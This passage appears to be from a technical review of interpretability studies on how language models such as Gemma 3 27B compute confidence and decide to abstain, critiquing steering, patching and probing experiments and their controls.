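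| Route from steering to abstention | Change in mediator per unit of steering | Change in log odds per unit of mediator | Effect on log odds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net confidence shift | +0.107 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67% |
| Policy shift | −0.0038 | +56.6 | −0.22 | 26% |
| Neither (direct effect) | – | – | −0.32 | – |

The researchers conclude that steering works mainly by moving confidence from the abstain option to the answers, and to a lesser extent by changing the policy.

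The two mediators' shares of the total effect add up to 93%, and the direct effect of −0.32 is another 39%, so the percentages do not divide the total into separate parts. The researchers note that effects on log odds need not add up in models of this kind, and they still consider the relative sizes meaningful. The published confidence interval for the direct effect, −0.24 to −0.09, does not include the estimate of −0.32, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

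The researchers checked whether question difficulty could explain the result. Steering might shift confidence more on easy questions, where a model also abstains less, so confidence shifts and abstention could appear linked for that reason alone. The share passing through the confidence shift was 71.0% when they measured difficulty by GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs, and 70.5% when they used Gemma's own success rate. These checks deal well with difficulty, but they don't address a problem with how the researchers defined the confidence shift.

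### A mediator that contains the decision

Gemma used greedy decoding, so it always output the most probable token. It therefore abstained when the abstain option was more probable than every answer, meaning that the best answer's margin over the abstain option was below zero. The net confidence shift is the change in this margin.

Without steering, confidence averages 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for the abstain option. On a question that starts at these values, the model abstains if the net confidence shift is below −0.12 and answers if it is above. Anyone who knows the starting margin and the shift can work out the decision without knowing the mechanism. A strong statistical link between the shift and abstention was therefore guaranteed, whatever information the steering vector carried.

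A vector that only made the model less likely to choose "5", the abstain option, would also produce a confidence shift. Suppose steering divides the abstain option's weight by 2.72 and leaves the scores of the four answers unchanged. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the abstain option falls from 0.25 to 0.11 and the best answer rises from 0.37 to 0.44. The measured confidence shift would be +0.21, even though the best answer's probability relative to the other three answers has not changed.

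The same arithmetic weakens another piece of evidence, because when the probability of one option falls, the combined probability of the others has to rise. Across 500 questions, 8 strengths and 11 layers, changes in the best answer's probability had a correlation of −0.89 with changes in the abstain option's probability. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as confidence moving in a coordinated way from one to the other, and they give the correlation as their reason for combining the two changes in one mediator.

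The problem also affects the split between confidence and policy. In the example above, steering changed only the model's readiness to abstain, which is policy, but the analysis would attribute some of the effect to confidence. The 67% share therefore probably overstates how much of the effect passed through confidence in the answer.

A better mediator would exclude the abstain option by rescaling the probabilities of the four answers to add up to 1. In the example, the best answer's rescaled probability is 0.49 both before and after steering, so the analysis would correctly record no change in confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used this rescaling to compare the model's confidence with and without an abstain option, but not in the mediation analysis, where they could apply it to the data they already have.

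The researchers acknowledge that a causal reading requires steering to change confidence first, and that change to then affect the decision. They measure both confidence and the decision from the same output probabilities, so neither measurement comes before the other. To show the order, an experimenter would have to measure confidence at an earlier layer, then block the change there and see whether the effect on abstention disappears.

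### What the vector may carry

The steering result does not depend on the mediation analysis. If a vector that carried only confidence changed how often the model abstained, that would be good evidence that the model uses confidence to decide whether to answer. But the margin used to build this vector includes the probability of abstaining, so the vector may not carry only confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues took activations from the abstention prompt, following the usual practice of building a steering vector in the same context in which it will be applied. The model also has confidence when it cannot abstain, but they argue that only the abstention prompt makes confidence part of an active decision, so a vector from that prompt is more likely to capture the confidence that the model uses. This reasoning is sensible, since a vector from a different prompt might fail for reasons unrelated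 to confidence. But when the model is deciding whether to abstain, its activations also reflect how close it is to abstaining.

Some features of the design reduce the problem. The experimenters used only questions that the model had answered, so the vector is not simply the difference between answering and abstaining. The two groups also differed in more than their readiness to abstain. Rescaling the average probabilities of the four answers to exclude the abstain option gives the best answer about 0.73 in the high-margin group and 0.40 in the low-margin group. The vector very likely includes some confidence in the answer, but it is unknown how much of its effect on abstention comes from that confidence.

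Part of the vector could encode a preference for or against the token "5". Balancing the groups stopped the vector from favouring any one of the numbers 1 to 4, but "5" always meant abstaining and was always more probable in the low-margin group. Moving the abstain option to a different position in each question would rule this out.

Without steering, Gemma's odds of abstaining were 43% lower when its confidence, measured beforehand with no abstain option, was 0.1 higher. One unit of steering lowered the odds by 56%. At the same rate, confidence would have to rise by about 0.15 to produce that drop. The measured rise was only 0.107, and part of that came from the fall in the abstain option's own probability. Steering therefore seems to have done more than raise confidence in the answer. The 0.15 figure is approximate and may be too high, because a noisy measure of confidence makes the relationship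 with abstention look weaker than it is.

There is also evidence that activations contain other information relevant to abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's activations from just before it answered questions, with no abstain option in the prompt. The probe predicted which questions Gemma would decline when it later had that option. After the researchers controlled for both token-probability confidence and stated confidence, the probe's predictions still had an AUROC of 0.77. Controls for the spread of probability over the four answers, or for question difficulty and topic, reduced this only to 0.75. They do not know what the extra information is. It could be a richer form of confidence that neither measure captures, or something else that leads the model to decline. A steering vector could include it in either case.

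General caution is one candidate. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, removing the cautionary wording from the abstention prompt lowered GPT-4o's abstention rate on one set of questions from 72% to 35%. The experimenters had measured its confidence separately, so the change in wording could not have altered that measure. A change in caution can therefore shift abstention by an amount comparable to the effect of steering in Gemma.

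### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct control would be to compute the vector from a prompt with no abstain option. The experimenters could compare Gemma's activations on questions where it gives its chosen answer a high probability with its activations on questions where it gives a low one, then add the resulting vector when the model can abstain. If abstention changed in the same way, a readiness to choose "5", the abstain option, could not explain the change, because the prompt did not offer that option when they recorded the activations.

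Another test would be to apply the existing vector to a prompt without an abstain option. If the vector represents confidence in the answer, adding it should still raise the probability of the chosen answer. If it only makes the model more willing to answer, that probability shouldn't change, because the model has to answer anyway. This would separate C from T in the formula more directly than the mediation analysis does.

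Using the same questions in both groups would be a further improvement. The high-margin and low-margin groups contained different questions, so their activations may also differ because of topic or phrasing, and averaging over 25 questions will not remove all of these differences. The researchers had already run Gemma 20 times on each question with the answer options reordered, so they could remove much of the question's effect by contrasting a confident run with an unconfident run on the same question.

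Adding and subtracting the vector have opposite effects, which makes general disruption an unlikely explanation but does not show how unusual the vector is. Testing random vectors of equal length would show how much abstention changes when the activations move in an arbitrary direction. Testing the vector on refusals unrelated to correctness, such as refusals of harmful requests, would show whether it affects declining in general.

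Kumaran and colleagues do not report a steering vector derived from a prompt without an abstain option, a random-vector control or a test on unrelated refusals in the paper or its supplement. The supplement's additional steering checks cover individual layers and question difficulty.

Two of these controls exist for another model. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built separate vectors for three reasons to decline: an ambiguous question, a question about something the model cannot know, and a harmful request. They used Qwen3-4B, a much smaller open model, and 64 pairs of prompts for each reason. The prompts in each pair shared a template and differed only in the part that should make the model decline. For example, one might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other who wrote a nonexistent novel.

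The three vectors changed how often Qwen3-4B abstained, mostly in the middle layers. Subtracting them made the model decline fewer of the questions it should have declined, and adding them made it decline more of the questions it should have answered. Random vectors had no effect on abstention. Vectors from matched pairs had larger effects than vectors from unrelated collections of prompts, which supports using the same questions on both sides of the contrast.

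Each vector also affected the other kinds of abstention, and Itai and colleagues conclude that the three directions share a component. A vector for missing knowledge can therefore influence whether the model refuses a harmful request, even though its chance of being right hardly matters to that decision. If Gemma has a similar component, low-confidence steering could have raised abstention by making the model more inclined to decline anything.

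This does not show that Gemma's vector worked that way. Itai and colleagues compared real subjects with invented ones and did not measure degrees of confidence. Their model also wrote open-ended replies, which another language model classified as answers or abstentions. But their result makes the missing test on unrelated refusals more important. If steering Gemma with the confidence vector also changed its response to harmful requests, at least part of the effect would be general. The confidence explanation would be much stronger if steering changed only the decisions on factual questions.

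### Willingness to answer without more knowledge

In *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied how prompts that give a model a role to play affect its answers on MMLU-E, a test with an explicit option to abstain. They found that roles mainly changed the model's willingness to commit to an answer rather than what it knew. They traced the effect to about 0.5% of the model's neurons, and could raise or lower the abstention rate by changing the activity of those neurons.

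They compare these neurons to a gain control, like the volume knob on an amplifier. In models that lacked the relevant knowledge, turning up the neurons produced what they call "unwarranted certainty". Gemma's results look similar. Steering it toward high confidence made it answer many more questions, with slightly lower accuracy on those it answered.

The finding that roles change willingness more than knowledge is consistent with either higher confidence or a lower threshold. Roles might act on a separate willingness to answer, which would correspond to a lower threshold on the comparison account. Steering Gemma might then have changed T and not C. But role-sensitive neurons could instead raise the model's estimate of its chance of being right without making it more accurate, just as a person can become more confident without learning anything and then answer more questions. In that case,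 their effect on abstention would fit the comparison account too. As with Gemma, a useful test would be to change the neurons' activity when the model has no option to abstain, and see whether its confidence in its answers changes.

Prompting experiments also show that models sometimes decline questions they could answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) estimates that in 32% to 41% of abstentions on answerable true-or-false questions, the model has the answer but its later layers override it. The estimates come from two independent methods, one of which was to remove the "Unknown" option and ask again. The share may differ for four-option questions like Gemma's, because switching formats changed the abstention rate by tens of percentage points. Still, if simply offering an abstain option causes some abstentions, a vector built with that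 option in the prompt could encode the tendency to choose it.

The steering experiment also covers only one model and one set of factual questions, and the model had to reply with a single number without reasoning first. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether steering would work the same way when uncertainty develops over a long chain of reasoning. No replication of the Gemma experiment or published reply to it seems to have appeared. The studies of Qwen3-4B and of role-sensitive neurons confirm that changing activations can control abstention, but neither repeats the test of confidence. In the closest follow-up, the same lead researcher found that a vector specific to stated confidence also shifts abstention.

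## Where inside the model is a stated confidence computed?

The steering experiment changed whether Gemma 3 27B answered. The model's confidence rating is a separate output and could come from a process unrelated to its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues looked for where the same model computes this rating.

Under the *on-request* hypothesis (the paper's "just-in-time"), the model goes back over the question and answer only when it has to give a rating. Under the *stored-retrieval* hypothesis (the paper's "cached retrieval"), the model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete, even if no one asks for a rating. It stores the result in the activations just after the answer and retrieves it if asked for a rating.

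### Why the position after the answer is a good test

The experimenters first had Gemma answer several thousand short factual questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They then gave it a new prompt containing the question, its answer, a line break, an instruction to rate the answer on the ten-class scale, and finally the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. They told the model not to reason before rating.

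Three token positions matter here. The *answer-generating position* is the colon just before the answer, where the model would generate the answer's first token if the prompt did not already supply it. The *post-answer position* is the line break directly after the answer. The *reporting position* is the last colon, where the model produces its rating.

Transformers move information between positions through *attention*. In these models attention is causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The activations at the line break are therefore the same whether the next words ask for a confidence rating or a French translation. If those activations already contain a confidence that later shapes the rating, the model must have computed it before the request.

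Both hypotheses predict that intervening at the reporting position will change the rating. Only stored retrieval predicts that intervening at the post-answer position will also have an effect specific to confidence, and that this effect will appear at earlier layers.

Activations at the post-answer position cannot depend on the request, but they can depend on the first sentence of the prompt, which tells the model that it will see an answer it gave earlier. That sentence might itself prompt the model to evaluate the answer. The activations also differ from those produced when Gemma first wrote its answers, because it is now reading them after a different prompt. An experimenter could remove the first sentence to test whether the model also evaluates its answers in ordinary use.

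### Steering at different positions

The experimenters built their steering vectors by contrasting 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" with 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the two groups did not differ in correctness. The main problem with the vector in the abstention experiment was that it could have encoded a readiness to choose the abstain option. These vectors avoid that problem because the prompt had no such option. The experimenters also had another model check the answers for words such as "maybe", and it found none.

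They added or subtracted the vectors at 6% or 15% of the length of the residual stream, one position and one layer at a time. They used 200 questions for each, half with high ratings and half with low ones. The average rating without steering was 0.55.

Steering at the post-answer position moved the rating up or down as intended, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the reporting position had its largest effect at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at either of two control positions (the token just after the line break and an earlier colon in the instructions).

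Steering also worked at the last token of the answer, but not at the first. Kumaran and colleagues left the last answer token out of their main argument because it is part of the answer, so changing its activations might change the rating only by changing what the answer appears to be.

Steering at the answer-generating position did not significantly change the rating. If the stated confidence were a readout of the state that produced the answer, this position would be the first place to look for it. Other tests there were consistent with the steering result. Restoring the position after corrupting it did not bring the rating back, and averaging out its activations disturbed the rating no more than doing so at a control position. A linear probe also found much less information about the rating there than after the answer.

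However, the steering vector for each position came from activations at that position, so a position with little information about the rating would yield a weak vector. The result shows that the confidence the model later reports is not stored there, but the model could still be uncertain when it chooses an answer.

Strong enough steering can also disrupt a network without changing anything meaningful. The experimenters checked for this by measuring the cosine similarity between steered and unsteered activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They say their interventions stayed well within the natural variation between questions. This is true of the weaker steering, but the stronger steering gave similarities of 0.992 to 0.995, below the 0.997 or 0.998 that marks the bottom 5% of natural variation. Steering by the same amount at the token after the line break had no effect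 on the rating, which is better evidence against disruption.

### Restoring and removing the stored information

The patching experiment used 200 questions on which Gemma was confident. When the experimenters overwrote the answer's tokens, Gemma's confidence ratings dropped to the lowest class.

At layer 25, restoring the post-answer position recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered effectively none (−1.4%). If the rating had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.24. Restoring the reporting position recovered almost all the lost confidence, but only after layer 30. This is unsurprising because the model computes its output directly from that position.

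Kumaran and colleagues point out that restoring a single position should not recover everything, because the corrupted answer still affected all the others. This is reasonable, but the patching result can't distinguish this explanation from one in which the model stored some of its confidence early and computed the rest after the request, since that would also produce a partial recovery.

In the opposite experiment, *mean ablation*, the experimenters left the answer intact and replaced the activation at one position with an average from 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. This average removes information specific to the question and does not represent medium confidence. Ablating the post-answer position partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Ablating the reporting position did so after layer 30, and ablating the control position had no effect.

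Later layers can reread the answer and rebuild what the ablation removed, and other positions may hold the same information. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second possibility in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a follow-up on error detection. They asked Gemma whether its own answers were right and used *d′* to measure how well its replies separated right answers from wrong ones. A *d′* of 0 means the replies carry no information about correctness. Corrupting the answer reduced *d′* from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the post-answer position recovered about 74% of the loss.

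Yet ablating the post-answer position alone had no effect on error detection. At layer 27, ablating the last answer token lowered d′ to 0.82, and ablating both positions lowered it to 0.31. The post-answer position therefore holds enough information to support much of the judgement, but the model can detect errors without it when the last answer token is intact.

### Swapping one question's confidence into another

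The swap experiment tests whether the post-answer position stores a confidence or just the answer.

Suppose Gemma has answered "form" to the question "What is the name for a hare's nest?" and rated the answer "Almost certain", which counts as 0.95. The experimenters pick a second question, called the donor, for which Gemma rated its answer "Really unlikely", or 0.15. They run the donor prompt and record the residual stream at its line break at layer 26. Then they run the hare prompt and replace the vector at its line break with the donor's. Later positions can still attend to all the words about the hare and its nest.

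In a hypothetical example, the average rating falls from 0.95 to 0.75 over many such swaps. Part of the fall may come from inserting any other question's vector, regardless of the model's confidence on that question. The experimenters therefore repeat the swap with donor questions that the model was also confident about. If the average then falls only to 0.90, general disruption accounts for 0.05 of the first fall, and the original donors' lower confidence accounts for the other 0.15.

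The experiment used 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence recipients, with donors matched by question and answer length. Only 221 low-confidence cases were available, so some were used more than once. Low-confidence vectors lowered the ratings of confident answers, and high-confidence vectors raised the ratings of unconfident ones. Both changes were larger than those from same-confidence swaps. The effect peaked at layer 26. It appeared at later layers for the reporting position and did not appear for the token after the line break.

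This is the best evidence in the paper that the model stores something like confidence. But low-confidence donors may have other things in common, such as obscure subjects or odd-looking answers. A vector that encoded the subject's obscurity would also lower the rating, even if the model had never estimated its chance of being right.

A swap between two answers to the same question, one rated high and one rated low, would remove most of this doubt. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, built steering vectors for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the differences in activation between such answers, so that the question's topic and difficulty could not contribute. Nobody appears to have tried the swap with this control.

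### Blocking the routes between positions

In the last set of interventions, the experimenters traced how the information travels. They set the attention from one position to another to zero, so the first could no longer use information from the second, and counted how often the rating changed.

They did this with the ten-class prompt and with a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. The ten-class prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the answer and the reporting position, and information can pass through any of them. The short prompt has few tokens there. For the short prompt, they blocked 12 consecutive layers at a time and ran 500 questions.

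| Prompt | Attention removed | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Reporting position to question and answer | About 10%, same as control |
| Short | Reporting position to post-answer position | About 21% |
| Short | Post-answer position to answer | About 20% |
| Ten-class | Reporting position to question and answer | About 10%, same as control |
| Ten-class | Reporting position to post-answer position | No effect |
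| Ten-class | All later positions to post-answer position | 20% |
| Ten-class | All later positions to last answer token | 50% |
| Ten-class | The same, except from the post-answer position | 20% |
| Ten-class | All later positions to whole answer | 70% |
| Ten-class | The same, except from the post-answer position | 40% |

In the short prompt, cutting off the post-answer position (the line break) from the answer did the most damage at layers 22 to 28. Cutting off the reporting position (the final colon) from the post-answer position did the most damage at layers 30 to 36. This order is consistent with information passing from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon.

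Comparing the last four rows shows that half the ratings changed when no later position could draw on the last answer token, but only a fifth changed when the post-answer position still could. The post-answer position can therefore pass on much of the information that the rest of the network uses.

These results count against one form of on-request computation, in which the reporting position computes the confidence by attending directly to the question and answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the results rule out on-request computation, but the instruction tokens also come after the request begins, and they can attend to the answer too. When the post-answer position was the only remaining route from the answer, 40% of ratings in the ten-class prompt still changed, so other positions that attend to the answer seem to contribute to the rating. These positions may only pass on copies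 of the same evaluation, or they may do some of the evaluating after the request begins.

The researchers note that blocking also cannot undo a transfer that happened in layers before the blocked ones. A block that leaves the rating unchanged is therefore weaker evidence than one that changes it. The researchers also have not identified which attention heads, the units within each layer that carry out attention, retrieve the stored information.

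### How much of the rating comes from token probabilities?

The confidence a model stores early could reflect only the probabilities of the tokens it chose, which would be a first-order account in Fleming and Daw's sense. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues measured how much of the variation in Gemma's confidence ratings different signals could predict across 3,000 questions.

The average log probability of the answer's tokens explained 8.4% of the variance in the ratings. Adding five other summaries, such as the lowest probability in the answer and the probability of its first token, raised this to only 10.0%. Adding the activations at the post-answer position to the same regression raised it by another 38 percentage points, to about 48%.

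Gemma's ratings therefore depend mostly on something other than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This is stronger evidence against a pure first-order account than any of the intervention results, but it doesn't rule out every version. The six summaries describe only the tokens the model chose. They omit how it spread probability over other possible answers, which could matter a great deal. For example, a chosen name may have a probability of 0.5 whether the remaining probability belongs to one rival name or is spread over a hundred unlikely ones.

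The 38-point gain also comes from around layer 40. Steering, patching and swaps at this position had their largest effects at layers 21 to 26, and the reporting position drew on it mainly at layers 30 to 36. The figure therefore measures how much information about the rating is present, which may be more than the model uses. For example, the probes could also predict the rating from the token after the line break, where steering and patching had no effect.

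The ratings also depend on the layout of the prompt, not just on the question and answer. When Gemma first answered the questions, the confidence instructions came at the start, and it rated each answer in the same run. Those ratings correlated at 0.63 with its later ratings of the same answers, so the two sets shared about 40% of their variance.

### Other prompts and models

The effects also appeared first after the answer and later at the reporting position when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with 28 layers. Steering had a weaker effect in Qwen. Qwen rarely used the ends of the scale, so the experimenters had to contrast answers rated "Likely" with answers rated "Unlikely", a much narrower gap than the one they used for Gemma.

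Results were more mixed for Magistral Small 24B, a reasoning model from Mistral AI. The experimenters had it reason through each question in writing, then showed it the question, its reasoning and its answer and asked it to rate its confidence without further reasoning. Patching the post-answer position restored much of its confidence, and swaps shifted its ratings, mostly upwards. About 92% of its ratings were "Almost certain", so high-confidence donors could make little difference except in the few low-rated cases.

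Ablating Magistral's post-answer position had no more effect than ablating the control. Probes found more information about the eventual rating as the written reasoning progressed, and about as much at the last token of the reasoning as at the line break after the answer. These results suggest that a reasoning model can build up its confidence while it works, which would make the position after the answer only one of several sources for the rating. None of these tests shows what happens when a model reasons about its confidence before stating it, because the experimenters suppressed reasoning at that stage in every model.

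A signal that affects one way of expressing doubt may also fail to affect another. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about an object hidden in one of several boxes. Some of the puzzles did not contain enough information to settle the answer. The researchers identified 20 features, patterns of activity in layers 20 to 29, that made the model more likely to use words such as "might". They tripled the activity of these features on puzzles where the model had been wrongly certain.

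When the model replied in ordinary words, the change corrected about 94% of the 34 errors. When it could reply "I don't know", the change corrected 30 of 82. When it had to give a confidence score from 1 to 5, the change corrected one of 241, because the model had already put an average probability of 0.95 on a score of 5. It had to give this score without first writing an answer, so it had no position after an answer from which to retrieve an evaluation. The result is consistent with stored retrieval in Gemma, but a mechanism found with one form of report may not apply to another.

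### Early does not mean accurate

A confidence that the model forms before anyone asks for it can still be wrong. In Gemma, the stated rating separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Whatever the model adds to token probability when it evaluates its answer, the resulting rating did not predict correctness any better.

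Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored information as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But a wrong answer can also fit well. "Sydney" is the right kind of answer to a question about the capital of Australia, so confidence based on fit would be high even though the answer is wrong.

Gemma's mistakes in the error-detection study follow this pattern. It endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. When the experimenters gave it wrong answers it had not produced, it rejected unrelated ones almost perfectly (d′ = 5.08) but was worse at rejecting plausible ones (d′ = 2.57). It was worst at rejecting its own mistakes (d′ = 1.67). A model's own mistakes are usually plausible to the model, so an evaluation based on plausibility would miss them most often.

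Some evidence suggests that the stored information covers more than how plausible the first answer looks. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma later changed, a probe at the post-answer position predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while Gemma's stated confidence was close to chance at 0.52. The corresponding probe in Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.77. If the stored information measured only the first answer's plausibility, it would not obviously predict whether the second answer would be right. The probe's advantage in Gemma is small, though.

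A model may also lose accuracy between storing its evaluation and reporting it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence figures in two smaller models to components that act at the reporting position. According to the summary in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Miao and Ungar found that the signals for calibration and stated confidence lie at right angles in the residual stream. Moving the activations along one direction leaves their position along the other unchanged, so a model can have information about how reliable its answer is and still state a confidence that doesn't reflect it.

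## How far do wording and plausibility determine the stated confidence?

The evaluation that Gemma 3 27B stores after its answer may be only one of several influences on the confidence it states. If stated confidence is partly a response to surface features, it should change with the wording of the prompt and barely fall when a plausible wrong answer replaces the right one. Both happen in small open models. These models also often contain information about correctness that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

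Some changes in wording easily shift the confidence a model states. To build their steering vectors, Miao and Ungar, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, added notes to a request for confidence, each meant to draw out a different level. On the questions they used, the same model stated more than 75% with some notes and less than 25% with others. The model was following instructions about how confident to sound, so this shows little about the confidence it states without them.

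In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues prompted Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer as different personas, such as an expert, a layperson, or someone of a given race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence followed stereotypes about those groups.

Stated confidence also responds too little to difficulty. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on easy ones. A model that always stated 80% would show the same pattern, since it would be 30 points overconfident on a test where it got half the answers right and 15 points underconfident where it got 95% right. The pattern shows that models' confidence varies less than their accuracy, though it doesn't show that they ignore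 difficulty.

### Confidence in answers supplied by the experimenter

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much a model's confidence depends on which answer it is rating. They used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. They began the model's reply with an answer they had chosen, so the model only had to write the probability that the answer was correct. They did not tell the model who had written the answer.

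The supplied answer was either the dataset's reference answer or a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The table shows average differences in stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two answers to the same question.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Right answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.056 |
| The same, where the benchmark itself lists the wrong answer as wrong | +0.083 |
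| Reference wording of a right answer minus an alternative correct wording | +0.152 |
| Model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
| Right answer minus the model's own wrong answer | −0.008 |

The right answer received higher confidence than the plausible wrong one in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. Counting ties as half, the right answer ranked higher 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

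Changing the wording of a right answer affected the stated confidence more than replacing it with a plausible wrong answer. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the experimenters compared the reference form with the first alternative on the list. When they supplied the alternative, the models gave the right answer slightly less confidence than the plausible wrong one. The reference form is also closer to how the models write, matching 77% of their own correct answers compared with 18% for the alternative. We would expect this pattern if familiarity raised the stated confidence.

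The difficulty of the questions can explain part of the result. A pair exists only if another model got the question wrong, so the pairs come mostly from hard questions. The models themselves answered only about 24% of these questions correctly. A model that cannot answer a question correctly should give similar confidence to two plausible candidates. But it should give both low confidence, so difficulty does not explain why the wrong answers received an average of 0.76.

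We can partly remove this explanation by looking at the questions the model got right. The right answer's advantage was 0.056 overall and 0.036 on the questions the model got wrong, which implies an advantage of between 0.11 and 0.12 on the questions it got right. So even when a model had produced the right answer itself, it gave a plausible wrong answer only slightly less confidence. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, which would make the advantage smaller than it is for answers the model knows.

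When the experimenters supplied the answer to an unrelated question, the models' average confidence fell to 0.18. These cases came from easier questions, so the figure is not directly comparable with the others, but it shows that stated confidence depends at least on whether an answer suits the question.

### How the measurement affects the comparison with token probability

Researchers often judge stated confidence by comparing it with the probability of the answer's tokens. Kim and Kang show that this comparison depends on the prompt used to calculate that probability. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and varied the prompt.

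Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.57 when measured after a bare question, and 0.76 when measured after the prompt that had originally produced the answer and the confidence figure. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in both comparisons, so it looked better than token probability with the bare question and worse with the original prompt. The average token probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt.

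Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, and the request for a probability hardly affected the ranking. A chat model given a bare question may tend to start with a full sentence, which would make a short answer improbable even when the model's confidence in it is high. A fair comparison should therefore use the prompt used to get the model's answer.

The choice of prompt affects any claim that stated confidence contains more or less information than token probability. Token probabilities explained little of the variation in Gemma 3 27B's ratings, but that result came from free-text answers, where the prompt can matter a great deal. With multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt moved the difference in AUROC between the two signals by only 0.043 on average and never reversed which one ranked answers better. The multiple-choice experiments on abstention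 are therefore less sensitive to the choice of prompt.

### What happens when a model sees its own answer

When experimenters measure stated confidence, they usually show the model the answer it gave. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing that answer changes the model's confidence. Their paper, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

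The experimenters asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked it to choose again, with a second prompt that either showed its first choice or replaced it with "xx". This prompt also included advice from another model, whose stated accuracy was between 50% and 100%. The adviser was fictitious, so the experimenters could make it agree, disagree or offer no opinion.

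Across all kinds of advice, showing the model its own answer reduced how often it switched, from 32.5% of cases to 13.1%. It never switched when its answer was visible and the adviser offered no opinion. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21, although its earlier choice was not new evidence about the city.

The experimenters tested whether the model was copying its earlier answer without processing the question again. They asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes showed it a wrong answer as its own. It changed 74.5% of the wrong answers and 8.8% of the right ones, so it was still processing the question.

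Opposing advice had the reverse effect. If the model is 80% confident in one option and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other, Bayes' rule says its confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. When its own answer was hidden, the model's confidence fell on average by 2.58 times the correct amount, which in this example would take it to about 37%. Agreeing advice moved it by about 1.1 times the correct amount.

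Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep an answer when that answer was visible, but the experimenters had no access to its token probabilities, so they could not measure its confidence.

All these confidence figures are token probabilities, not stated confidence. They show that text in the prompt can bias even a measure that doesn't depend on the model describing itself, but the rise of 0.21 may not carry over to stated confidence. Kim and Kang cite closer evidence from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), who found that chat models are less confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as the user's than when they gave it themselves.

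### The components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues searched Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for a *circuit* that produces high confidence in wrong answers. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of a behaviour. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, the experimenters made a second prompt that replaced the model's answer with the right one and changed nothing else. They measured how strongly the model favored high confidence by taking the average logit of six numbers between 70 and 99 and subtracting the average logit of six numbers between 0 and 30. They kept only the cases in which inserting the right answer sharply lowered this measure.

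To find the circuit, they scored every connection in the network. Each score was the difference in the connection's signal between the two prompts, multiplied by the confidence measure's sensitivity to small changes in that signal. They averaged this sensitivity over five points between the two prompts, because a component that is already fully active may barely respond at any single point.

The 3,000 highest-scoring connections made up less than 0.6% of the total. Keeping only these preserved roughly 70% or more of the effect on confidence, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the tendency towards high numbers. The most important components were in the middle and later layers, and at least eight of the top ten were the same across datasets.

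The experimenters then changed the activations of the top ten components while the model rated all its answers, not just the selected ones. They subtracted the average difference between the original and corrected prompts. On PopQA, subtracting at the best strength reduced Llama's expected calibration error from 0.57 to 0.02 and Qwen's from 0.49 to 0.11. The gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, were smaller.

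These interventions show that the components affect stated confidence, but not that the corrected figures reflect a better judgement. A model that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, would have zero calibration error, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues do not report an AUROC, which would measure that distinction. They do show that fitting a curve to the stated figures afterwards reduces Llama's calibration error on PopQA to 0.008 without changing the model.

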